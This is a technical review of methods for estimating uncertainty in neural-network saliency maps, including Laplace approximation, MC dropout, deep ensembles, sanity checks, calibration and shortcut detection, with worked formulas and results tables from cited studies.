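The Laplace approximation is applied after training. It places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) as its covariance, so weights vary most in directions where the loss is flattest. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to use without simplifying it. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists the usual simplifications, which replace the Hessian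 with the Fisher information and then compress that matrix. The crudest version keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight.

| Method | What varies | Training required | Works on an existing network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | All random choices in training | One run per network | No |
| MC dropout | Which units are zero | One run with dropout | If it has dropout layers |
| MC DropConnect | Which weights are zero | One run with DropConnect | If it was trained this way |
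| Flipout | Weights drawn from learned Gaussians | One run with about twice the parameters | No |
| Diagonal Laplace | Weights drawn from a Gaussian around the trained ones | None, but one pass over the training data | Yes |

The approximations save training time, but every sampled network still needs its own saliency map. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026), one occlusion map takes 74 passes through the network, so 100 Laplace samples take 7,400 passes, while an ensemble of five would take 370. Ensembles can still be slower where memory or loading time matters. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that an ensemble of five took about four times as long to run as an MC dropout model.

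*VOLTA* (2026) describes Masksembles as a compromise between MC dropout, which takes less computation, and ensembles, which are more reliable. It also cites a 2022 comparison of ensembles, MC dropout, DropConnect and Flipout, in which ensembles were best at separating uncertainty due to noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. That comparison concerned predictions, and a method that does well on predictions may still give misleading saliency maps.

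### The spread depends on the settings

A small calculation shows what determines the spread under dropout. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to unit $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to the class score. The gradient at pixel $i$ is the sum of $v_j w_{ji}$ over the active units. Dropout at rate $p$ removes each unit with probability $p$, and most software divides the remaining signals by $1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the gradient across passes is then

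$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{j\ \text{active}} (v_j w_{ji})^2.$$

The first factor is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, so the same weights give a deviation map with values twice as large at the higher rate. The formula does not depend on how firmly the training data determined a weight. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi make the same criticism of dropout, and *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) adds that dropout samples are hard to defend as draws from a true Bayesian posterior.

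Rescaling the spread would not necessarily correct it. In the particle study, MC dropout gave more uncertainty than an ensemble where the ensemble was fairly certain and less where the ensemble was most uncertain, so no single scaling factor can correct both errors.

The Laplace approximation also has settings to choose. Its diagonal version gives weight $i$ a variance of $1/(sF_i + \lambda)$, where $F_i is the weight's Fisher information, $\lambda$ is the prior precision and $s$ is a scale factor. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used $\lambda = 10^5$ and $s = 10^{11}$. The *Unified Framework* study by Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^2$ and $s = 1.75\times 10^{10}$ for a smaller network on the same kind of task. A weight with no Fisher information would have a standard deviation of about 0.003 in the first study and 0.1 in the second. The weight decay in both studies corresponds to a prior precision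 of only about 1.3, if the training loss was averaged over the 12,960 examples, as is usual.

Both studies tuned the scale so that the sampled networks' predictions matched a target, such as the original network's accuracy and entropy. This is a sensible way to set the uncertainty of predictions, but it cannot set the uncertainty of saliency maps, because networks with the same predictions can have very different maps.

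### What samples near one solution miss

The earlier example of two pixels that always match shows what the approximations can miss. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, both pixels are always 1, and the initial weights have variance 1. Across many retraining runs without weight decay, the first weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71.

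With a prior of the same variance, the full Laplace approximation has the precision matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1001 & 1000 \\ 1000 & 1001 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its inverse gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.71, the same as retraining. The diagonal version keeps only the two entries of 1001 and gives 0.03. Changing one weight alone would worsen the fit, but changing both in opposite directions would not, and the diagonal has no information about joint changes.

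DropConnect misses the variation in another way. At a rate of 0.5, it changes a network with weights $(0.8, 0.2)$ to have a weight of 0 or 1.6 for the first pixel and 0 or 0.4 for the second. It never produces a negative weight, although retraining can produce weights of $(-0.1, 1.1)$. The deviation map is $(0.8, 0.2)$, identical to the saliency map.

The full Laplace approximation works here because the network is linear and has one connected set of solutions. In a deep network, a Gaussian around one solution is unlikely to include the others.

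Samples near one solution can still produce different saliency maps. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi show three Laplace samples that correctly classify a voltage signal as containing both flicker and a sag (a temporary drop in voltage). One map highlights the sag, one the flicker and one both. When they sorted 500 maps of another signal into five clusters, the highlighted region shifted gradually from cluster to cluster, which looks more like a continuous range than five separate strategies.

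### Comparing the samplers on voltage signals

Voltage signals are useful for testing because researchers can generate them and know exactly where each disturbance is. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to recognise 15 kinds of disturbance. They compared occlusion maps from 100 Laplace samples, 100 dropout samples and an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the share of the score that falls on the disturbance (relevance mass accuracy) and the overlap between the highest-scored points and the disturbance (IoU).

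| Networks | Summary of the maps | Relevance mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Single map | 0.671 | 0.718 |
| Laplace | 5th percentile | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Laplace | 25th percentile | 0.685 | 0.718 |
| MC dropout | Mean | 0.628 | 0.688 |
| MC dropout | 5th percentile | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Ensemble | Mean | 0.625 | 0.699 |
| Ensemble | 5th percentile | 0.642 | 0.674 |

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that the Laplace samples stay close to the original solution, so their percentiles filter out noise, while ensemble members use different features, which blurs the combined map. This is plausible, but it makes the comparison a poor guide to explanation uncertainty, because a sampler that never changed the weights would score exactly as well as the original network and beat every summary of the ensemble. The original network may also have been unusually good by chance, which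 the five test splits can't rule out because they all use the same trained network.

Chen and colleagues found a different ranking with their smaller network. On the seven disturbances that were hardest to locate, the mean map of an ensemble had an IoU of 0.299, compared with 0.257 for both the original network and Laplace, and 0.252 for MC dropout. The ensemble ranked last on relevance mass accuracy. The Laplace result was again close to the original network's, as expected if Laplace samples stay very near the original solution.

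### Do deviation maps contain separate information?

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro tested whether mean and deviation maps identify the pixels that matter to a prediction. They used a small VGG-style network with three convolutional blocks and two dense layers, and images from CIFAR-10 and FER+, a set of faces labelled with eight expressions. They combined four sampling methods (ensembles, MC dropout, DropConnect and Flipout) with two saliency methods (Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients).

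For each combination, they deleted and inserted pixels in the order given by the mean map, and then in the order given by the deviation map. A better map has a higher insertion area and a lower deletion area. For CIFAR-10 trucks, with an ensemble and Guided Backpropagation, the two maps did almost equally well. The mean map had an insertion area of 0.80 and a deletion area of 0.62, and the deviation map had 0.78 and 0.59.

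The same is true across the dataset. The table averages their results over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Sampling method | Saliency method | Insertion: mean map | Insertion: deviation map | Deletion: mean map | Deletion: deviation map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Guided Backpropagation | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble | Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| MC dropout | Guided Backpropagation | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
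| MC dropout | Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| DropConnect | Guided Backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DropConnect | Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Flipout | Guided Backpropagation | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flipout | Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The simplest explanation is that the deviation map mostly reflects the size of the scores. If members agree on the pattern but differ in its overall strength, the deviation at each pixel is proportional to the absolute mean, so both maps rank the pixels the same way. DropConnect had this effect in the two-pixel example.

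Brightness can also link the two maps. Bley and colleagues work out the case of linear members whose maps multiply each weight by the pixel's value, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline. The variance at pixel $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i).$$

A black pixel has no variance, even if its weight differs greatly between ensemble members, and a bright pixel tends to have high values on both maps.

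Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's tables do not show whether this happened. One could check by correlating the deviation map with the absolute mean map, or by deleting pixels in order of deviation among those with similar means. The comparison also lacks a random deletion order, so it is unclear how much better than chance either map is.

On voltage signals, the deviation map can be quite different from the mean map. For the seven hardest disturbances in Chen and colleagues' study, the ensemble's variance map had an IoU of 0.102, compared with 0.299 for the mean map. For swells (temporary rises in voltage), it was 0.115 compared with 0.773. In examples of sags and interruptions, the members' maps differed most around the beginning and end of the disturbance. The coefficient of variation located interruptions better than the mean map, with an IoU of 0.332 compared with 0.105. These tests measured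 location, not the effect of deleting points, but they show that a deviation map can contain information separate from the mean map.

The CIFAR-10 table is not a sound basis for ranking the sampling methods. Ensembles have much higher deletion areas than the other methods but similar insertion areas. The networks were trained differently, and a network whose class score stays high on damaged images will have a large deletion area whatever order the pixels are removed in. On FER+, some of the Flipout networks' class scores rose as supposedly important pixels were removed.

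### Is Guided Backpropagation more certain or less sensitive?

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that any of the four sampling methods gives useful and highly confident explanations when combined with Guided Backpropagation. They base this mainly on example images, including a truck and a surprised face. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant areas more strongly than Integrated Gradients and had lower deviations.

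The deletion and insertion tests do not clearly support this preference. On CIFAR-10, Guided Backpropagation's mean maps had lower deletion areas with all four sampling methods, but Integrated Gradients' mean maps had higher insertion areas with all four. The average results for ensembles on FER+ were split the same way.

Low spread may also mean that a saliency method responds little to the weights. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change. By Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's reasoning, an edge detector that ignored the network would give the most confident maps, because they would not vary with the weights.

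Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's later experiments, in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024), give some evidence against complete insensitivity. Randomising the weights reduced the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and new mean maps from Guided Backpropagation to about 0.1. However, they randomised the network starting at the input, while Adebayo and colleagues started at the output. Changing the first filters alters a map's texture even if the map still outlines the same objects, so a low SSIM does not show that the map reflects what the network learned.

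### Sanity checks for explanation uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye proposed that explanation uncertainty should rise when a network loses information. In their weight test, the deviation should increase as more layers have their weights randomized. In their label test, the deviation should be higher for a network trained on random labels than for one trained on correct labels.

The CIFAR-10 experiment instead measured the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation, using a small convolutional network with MC dropout. The table shows the results for random labels, where an SSIM of 1 would mean that the maps had not changed.

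| Saliency method | SSIM of mean maps | SSIM of deviation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye count both methods as passing. But a low SSIM shows only that the deviation map changed, which could happen because the uncertainty fell. In the weight test, the example mean and deviation maps from Integrated Gradients became almost blank. The uncertainty in these examples therefore fell, contrary to the stated expectation, but the SSIM dropped as it would have if the uncertainty had risen.

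The difference between 0.894 and 0.510 may also come partly from the scale of the maps. In the examples for the label test, the colour scale for deviations ended at 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and at 0.25 for Guided Backpropagation. With the usual SSIM constants for scores between 0 and 1, two unrelated patterns with equal averages have an SSIM of about 0.82 if their standard deviation is 0.01, and about 0.15 if it is 0.05.

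A second experiment measured the deviation directly, but on California house prices instead of images. It used a small fully connected network with eight input features.

| Sampling method | Guided Backpropagation: weights | Guided Backpropagation: labels | LIME: weights | LIME: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
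| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only ensembles passed every test. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye state in the abstract that ensembles also seem to pass with Integrated Gradients, but their summary of results contains no such test. All the image results came from dropout. They also conclude that dropout always passes, although it failed twice on the housing data.

The size of the deviation is a questionable measure for these checks. By the dropout formula above, replacing trained weights with smaller random ones shrinks the deviation, regardless of how much information the network has lost. Fitting random labels may require larger weights, which would increase it. A ratio such as the corrected SNR removes the effect of overall scale. For an ensemble, this ratio should fall towards zero when every member has independent random weights, unless the saliency method produces the same outlines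 regardless of the weights.

### The same variance as an explanation of doubt

Schiller and colleagues use the variance at each pixel as an uncertainty attribution. They evaluated these attributions with MC dropout and DropConnect on MNIST and a table of wine measurements, but left out deep ensembles because of the computation required. In one test, they removed the highest-scored pixels and measured how the variance of the prediction changed. On MNIST, DropConnect scored about 0.50 and MC dropout about 0.75 (lower is better). However, DropConnect affected only the last layer, while dropout affected all the fully connected layers, so the difference may not come from the sampling method. The scores of individual images were also nearly uncorrelated across saliency methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.04. Schiller and colleagues warn that removing pixels can create new uncertainty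 by making the image unfamiliar.

Another of their tests inverts the colours of random patches and checks whether the changed pixels move up the ranking. On MNIST, the average score was negative for every method. This may be partly because the formula divides the change in rank by the original rank. A pixel that rises from rank 700 to rank 10 scores 0.99, but one that falls from 10 to 700 scores −69.

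Schiller and colleagues predicted the variances from the drop rate and one network's weights and activations, using a linear approximation similar to the dropout formula above. With DropConnect on MNIST, the predicted and sampled variances had cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.99 for LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They count this agreement as a strength, since it shows that uncertainty passes reliably into the map. It also means that one trained network almost entirely determined the pattern of the variances, so sampling could add very little information about what another training run would produce.

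Uncertainty attribution does not even require several networks. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, train one network to output an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}.$$

Vacuity measures missing evidence. With ten classes, it is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the evidence adds up to 90. It is still 0.1 if those 90 units are split evenly between two classes, even though the evidence then conflicts. Jeong and colleagues draw separate maps of missing and conflicting evidence. Both maps come from a single set of weights, so neither shows how the explanation would vary after retraining.

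### What calibration could mean

Weather forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. Explanation uncertainty can't be checked this way, because nobody observes the correct saliency map. Calibration therefore needs another target, and the meaning of the uncertainty estimates depends on which target is chosen.

The easiest target is another draw from the same sampler. If the draws are exchangeable (their order carries no information), a new score at a given pixel falls between the $k$-th and $\ell$-th smallest of $S$ scores with probability

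$$\frac{\ell-k}{S+1}.$$

In an ensemble of five, the range between the lowest and highest scores of four members should contain the fifth member's score 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues measured 60.1 per cent. For the 90 per cent bands built from 20 samples, they measured coverage of 82.1 per cent for MC dropout and 81.7 per cent for Laplace, where about 82 to 83 per cent was expected. They state that they did not compare the bands with a true posterior distribution. Good coverage is close to mathematically guaranteed in this test, and a method that gave every network the same map would have perfect coverage with a band of zero width.

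Coverage at each pixel also does not guarantee coverage of the whole map. If an image had 50 independent pixels, each with a 90 per cent band, a new map would fall entirely inside the bands only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

It is more useful to test the bands against the maps of newly trained networks. This would mean building the bands from dropout or Laplace samples, training several new networks and counting how often their scores fall inside. In the two-pixel example, the diagonal Laplace band for the first weight runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. It contains 90 per cent of the Laplace draws but only about 6 per cent of the values from retrained networks. Drawing more samples would not help. In Chen and colleagues' error bound, one term shrinks as the number of samples grows, but the term for the distance between the approximate and ideal distributions does not change.

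Someone who reports a mean map needs yet another target, the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. With 30 independently trained networks and a deviation $s_i$ computed with the $n-1$ divisor, an approximate 95 per cent interval at pixel $i$ is

$$\bar R_i \pm 2.05\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{30}}.$$

Researchers could test these intervals with a much larger second ensemble. The intervals are far narrower than the spread of individual maps, so anyone reporting uncertainty has to state whether they are showing the intervals or the spread.

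A wide spread might also be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested this by adding noise to the voltage signals. At one noise level, accuracy fell from 98 to 30 per cent while the average deviation of the Laplace maps stayed at 0.046. At the highest level, accuracy was 12 per cent and the deviation had risen only to 0.053. The width of the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles rose more clearly, from 0.117 to 0.155. The occlusion scores in these maps measure changes in the correct class's probability, so they can vary little once the network puts that probability near zero. Dividing the deviation by the size of the scores might make it a better warning, but this would still need testing on signals the network misclassifies.

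## Does agreement between ensemble members show that a saliency map is right?

Agreement between ensemble members does not show that a saliency map is right. The saliency method may make the same error for every member, or every member may rely on the same misleading cue. Disagreement does not show that the maps are wrong either, because the members may use different parts of the image. Comparing maps cannot distinguish these cases, so one has to test the networks themselves.

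### Four cases

Suppose ten networks all label a photograph "dog". Their saliency maps may agree or disagree, and in either case the maps may or may not be faithful to what the networks' outputs depend on.

| | Faithful maps | Unfaithful maps |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree | Every network relies on the dog's face, and every map highlights the face | Every network relies on the grass, but the saliency method draws the strongest edges in the image, which are on the face |
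| Members disagree | Five networks rely on the face and five on the legs, and each map highlights the right part | Every network relies on the face and legs equally, but the saliency method picks out one or the other at random |

The two cells in each row can contain the same ten maps. Cosine similarity, the SNR and top-k overlap depend only on the maps, so they have the same values in both cells.

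A simple model shows where the information gets lost. Let $U^{(m)}$ be the correct map for member $m$, $B$ the error that the saliency method makes for every member, and $E^{(m)}$ an error with mean zero that differs between members:

$$R^{(m)} = U^{(m)} + B + E^{(m)}.$$

If the errors are unrelated to the correct maps, the variance at pixel $i$ is $\mathrm{Var}(U_i) + \mathrm{Var}(E_i)$. This sum does not include the shared error $B$, so a small variance is not evidence that $B$ is small. Adding members brings the mean map closer to $\bar U + B$, so averaging does not remove $B$. A large variance could come from either term.

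Agreement makes large random errors and large differences between members unlikely. It should raise confidence in a map only if faithful maps agree more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose half of all maps are faithful, and faithful maps agree 70 per cent of the time. If unfaithful maps agree 30 per cent of the time, agreement raises the probability that a map is faithful from 50 to 70 per cent. But if the unfaithful maps come from a method that draws edges, they always agree, and agreement lowers the probability to 41 per cent.

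### Tests that separate the cases

When members agree, randomising their weights can reveal that a saliency method is drawing edges, because its maps will still show the dog's face afterwards. Covering parts of the image tests more directly whether the networks rely on the face. If they do, their probability for "dog" should fall more when something realistic covers the face than when it covers an equal area of grass.

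When members disagree, rerunning the saliency method on one network detects only sampling noise. A cross-test covers the region that one member's map highlights and records how every member responds. This can also detect errors from a deterministic method. The table gives invented results for two members, where each number is the fall in the probability of "dog" when the region is covered.

| | Different cues: face covered | Different cues: legs covered | Unfaithful maps: face covered | Unfaithful maps: legs covered |
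|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member whose map highlights the face | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Member whose map highlights the legs | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

We can compare two members by subtracting, for each one, the drop caused by covering the other member's region from the drop caused by covering its own, then averaging the two results. The average is 0.5 if the members use different cues and 0 if they use the same ones. It stays at 0 if one member is simply more fragile, or if the face matters more than the legs to both. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues ran part of such a test when they applied one network's mask to a retrained network, which still usually recognised Alzheimer's disease.

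Few studies of retraining include this step. Apicella and colleagues compared maps across pools of 100 networks and warned that low overlap between two networks' maps does not prove that the networks work by different causal mechanisms.

### Networks near the consensus are more accurate

The best evidence that agreement is informative comes from *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, which found that networks whose maps were closer to the average over a large set of networks tended to be more accurate. The correlation between closeness and accuracy was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad across 81 ImageNet classifiers, and 0.91 and 0.88 across 85 bird classifiers. The closeness scores did not depend much on which networks formed the average. When the study scored 16 ResNets against 20 randomly chosen sets of networks, the scores had an average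 correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

The more accurate bird classifiers also had maps that matched the bird's outline better, with correlations above 0.9. These networks quite likely rely on the bird. But the same correlations could arise if weaker networks merely had noisier maps, since noise moves a map away from both the average and the outline.

This comparison also would not expose a misleading cue that all the networks had learned. If the cue appeared in both the training and test photographs, the networks that used it best could be both the most accurate on the test and the closest to the average.

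### When every member learns the same shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task. Suppose a network is trained to detect a disease from scans taken at two hospitals. At one hospital, 80 per cent of the patients have the disease and the scanner leaves a mark in the corner of every image. At the other, 20 per cent have it and there is no mark. If each hospital supplies half the scans, a network that uses only the mark can be right 80 per cent of the time.

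Every member of an ensemble could learn this rule. Their maps would all highlight the corner, and covering the mark would lower the predicted probability of disease. The maps would be stable and faithful but contain no information about what the disease looks like. At a third hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, the ensemble would label everyone healthy.

A saliency map that highlights a shortcut, such as a mark on the scan, is very useful to an auditor but doesn't help a scientist looking for signs of the disease. Covering the mark cannot show whether it is a shortcut or a real sign, because the network depends on both in the same way. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge or different data, such as scans from a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the disease.

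*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which medical classifiers used scanner type, text markers, chest drains and surgical skin markings as shortcuts. A person might spot some of these on a saliency map, but other features are harder to recognise. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible.

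### Locating shortcuts with OSCAR

Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, tests for shortcuts by comparing three networks. The test network is the one being audited. The attribute network predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The baseline network does the same task as the test network, but its training data are balanced so that the attribute does not help predict the label.

OSCAR divides every test image into the same regions and ranks them by their average saliency score. Each network's profile is the median rank of each region over all the images. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the correlations between the profiles of the test ($T$), attribute ($A$) and baseline ($B$) networks, the main result is the partial correlation

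$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

The partial correlation measures the similarity between the test and attribute networks that the baseline does not account for. Suppose $r_{TA}$ is 0.5. If $r_{TB}$ is 0.8 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.04, because the test and attribute networks resemble each other mainly in ways that the baseline shares. If $r_{TB}$ is 0.2 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.1, the partial correlation is 0.49.

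Achara and colleagues made sex a shortcut in three tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The biased training set for faces had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlations with Grad-CAM were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces.

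A simpler check, using a linear classifier to read a person's gender from the network's internal features, would have been misleading. The classifier's AUC was 0.982 for the biased ResNet50 and almost as high, 0.972, for the balanced one. A network can thus contain information about an attribute without relying on it much.

Achara and colleagues tested the regions that OSCAR identified by reweighting the networks' last feature maps. They reduced the influence of regions linked to the shortcut and increased that of regions linked to the task. For comparison, they moved the weights to random positions. The table shows the accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of label and sex.

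| Network and task | Unchanged | OSCAR weights | Randomly moved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The result for ResNet50 on faces is strong evidence that the regions matter to the network's errors. But some settings reverse a region's contribution instead of just weakening it, so part of the gain may come from counting the shortcut as evidence for the opposite answer. The method made little difference for X-rays. Achara and colleagues suggest that the cues for sex are spread across the chest, and the fluid does not always appear in the same place.

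OSCAR can only find a shortcut linked to an attribute that someone already suspects and has recorded. For example, balancing the baseline's data by sex would not remove a scanner mark. If all three networks relied on the mark, the partial correlation would remove it along with everything else they shared. Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons, such as hair colour in one and hair length in the other.

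The p-values may also be too small, because the significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet50 has only 7 by 7 cells for the images in the study, and enlarging it to fill a finer grid gives neighbouring regions nearly identical values.

### Do conclusions about regions survive retraining better?

Achara and colleagues found the stable correlations mentioned earlier for ResNet50 and InceptionV3 on the face task, where they retrained all three networks with different seeds and used Grad-CAM. For other networks, stability depended more on the saliency method. VGG16 was more stable under LRP, and MobileNetV3-Large was more stable under Grad-CAM. They also tested a vision transformer with 100 seeds, using a version of LRP designed for transformers, and reported similar stability.

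They attribute the stability to averaging within regions, which smooths noise, and to using ranks, which removes differences in scale. Taking the median over the test images should help as well. Suppose retraining changes a region's score in two ways: a consistent shift across all images, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, and independent changes in individual images, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average over $N$ images then varies between networks with variance

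$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}.$$

If $\sigma_a^2$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.9, the standard deviation is 1 for a single image and 0.32 for 1,000 images. More images would hardly reduce it further. If one network consistently relies on the mouth and another on the eyes, their profiles will differ however many photographs are used.

The stability may also be partly due to all the networks starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so that changing the seed made less difference than it would have if training had started from random weights. Even so, the result fits Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' finding that the masks of retrained networks differed but parts of the hippocampal area were always among the most affected regions.

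Conclusions about large regions over a whole dataset are therefore more likely to stay the same after retraining than pixel maps of single images. They are also less specific, because a finding that a group of networks generally relies on the lower face does not establish which part of a particular photograph any one network used. The regions must also line up across images, as they do in cropped faces and registered brain scans but not in images of lesions that can appear anywhere.

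### Comparing ensemble maps with doctors' annotations

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, compared ensemble saliency maps with lesions that experts had outlined. Some networks detected diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Others detected active neovascular age-related macular degeneration (AMD), in which fluid collects in or under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. For each task, the researchers trained five ResNet50 and five InceptionV3 networks, starting from ImageNet weights. For retinopathy, each network in an ensemble was also trained on a different selection of the images.

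| | Diabetic retinopathy | Active AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single networks | 84.2–86.2% | 85.8–91.7% |
| Accuracy of ResNet50 ensemble | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of InceptionV3 ensemble | 86.9% | 92.9% |
| Annotated images compared | 81 | 52 |

The members' maps sometimes highlighted different lesions even when every member was correct. In one photograph, the first two ResNets' maps highlighted a soft exudate (a pale patch where nerve fibres are damaged), but the other three did not. The fifth network's map also left out nearby haemorrhages. Ayhan and colleagues interpret this as diversity in how the networks reach their predictions. That is plausible, but they altered images only to test the ensemble's output and did not compare the members' responses, so errors could also explain the differences.

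To measure the match with the experts, they averaged the members' maps and calculated the Dice loss

$$D = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i R_iS_i}{\sum_i R_i^2 + \sum_i S_i^2},$$

where $R$ is the saliency map and $S$ is the experts' annotation. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if there is no overlap. Of 14 saliency methods, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the retinopathy annotations best. For AMD, Guided Backpropagation was again among the best, together with several versions of LRP, but it did significantly better than SmoothGrad. The ranking of methods also depended on the architecture.

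These scores are somewhat optimistic because Ayhan and colleagues processed the maps to enlarge the highlighted areas and, for each combination of disease, architecture and saliency method, chose the setting that best matched the annotations.

A good match between a saliency map and lesion outlines is not evidence that the map is faithful to the network. A program that marked small, high-contrast spots without using any network could match the outlines of many lesions. Ayhan and colleagues note that earlier work found Guided Backpropagation insensitive to the object class on ImageNet. Computing the same Dice losses for networks with random weights would show how much of the match depends on what the networks learned.

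A map can also correctly show which pixels a network used and still match the annotation poorly. The maps suggested that the networks recognised large pockets of fluid by their edges. If a network used only 25 of the 100 pixels in an annotated lesion, a map that marked exactly those 25 would have a Dice loss of 0.6.

Ayhan and colleagues' other test is more relevant to faithfulness. They replaced patches of the image with noise, starting with those ranked highest by a saliency map or by the experts' annotations, and measured how far the ensemble's probability of disease fell. For retinopathy, the annotations did about as well as Guided Backpropagation, the best saliency method on average. But they made this comparison after replacing 40 of the 64 patches, so the test is very coarse.

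For AMD, after about 6 per cent of the image had been replaced, the order from Integrated Gradients had lowered the probability significantly more than the experts' order. The experts' curve flattened once the annotated fluid was gone, but replacing more patches in the order of the saliency maps kept lowering the probability. The networks therefore seem to have used features that the experts had not marked. The maps highlighted the fovea, the centre of the retina, whose shape can change when fluid collects. Noise can itself disturb a network, so more realistic replacements would make the evidence stronger.

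### Explanations that form groups

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* uses EvoXplain, a method that looks for distinct groups of explanations before they are averaged. In the main experiment, 10,000 logistic regression models learned to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of weight penalty. Their average accuracy was 98.4 per cent. LIME's explanations formed two groups in every split, one for strong penalties and one for weak penalties. The groups' accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but their top genes differed. For example, the gene HMGCS2 was in the strongly penalised group's top 50 in 73 splits, but never in the weakly penalised group's.

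Explanations changed gradually with the penalty, and the groups were not sharply separate. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 between the groups, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 within them. With SHAP, the number of groups varied between two and six. Because clustering divided a continuous range into parts, the number of groups is less informative than how the explanations changed with the penalty.

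Logistic regression of this kind has one best solution for a given dataset and penalty. Retraining it with a different seed would therefore give the same explanation every time, even though equally reasonable penalties would have produced other explanations. Agreement between models shows only that an explanation is stable under the changes the researchers made, which in this case would be changes to the seed.

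The study also retrained boosted decision trees and a deep network with different seeds. The trees' explanations clustered around one explanation. Most of the deep networks also had similar explanations, but a minority had explanations with the opposite signs. This may be partly because the study explained a single logit, which can rise while the probability of its class falls. None of the models classified images, so the study does not show how often convolutional networks split into groups like this.

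### What a careful report should contain

A report on an ensemble's saliency maps should give the following information:

- The number of networks, and how much the results change when one resamples them. In a check by Apicella and colleagues, the estimated share of networks close to the best accuracy had a typical standard deviation of 0.097 with ten networks and 0.032 with 100. They caution that 100 may not be enough for other measures or datasets.
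- What varied between the networks and what stayed fixed, including pretrained weights, the training images and settings such as weight decay.
- The mean map and the deviation map, with the class they explain and the similarity expected by chance. Apicella and colleagues also recommend flagging inputs on which the networks disagree substantially, instead of showing one explanation without qualification.
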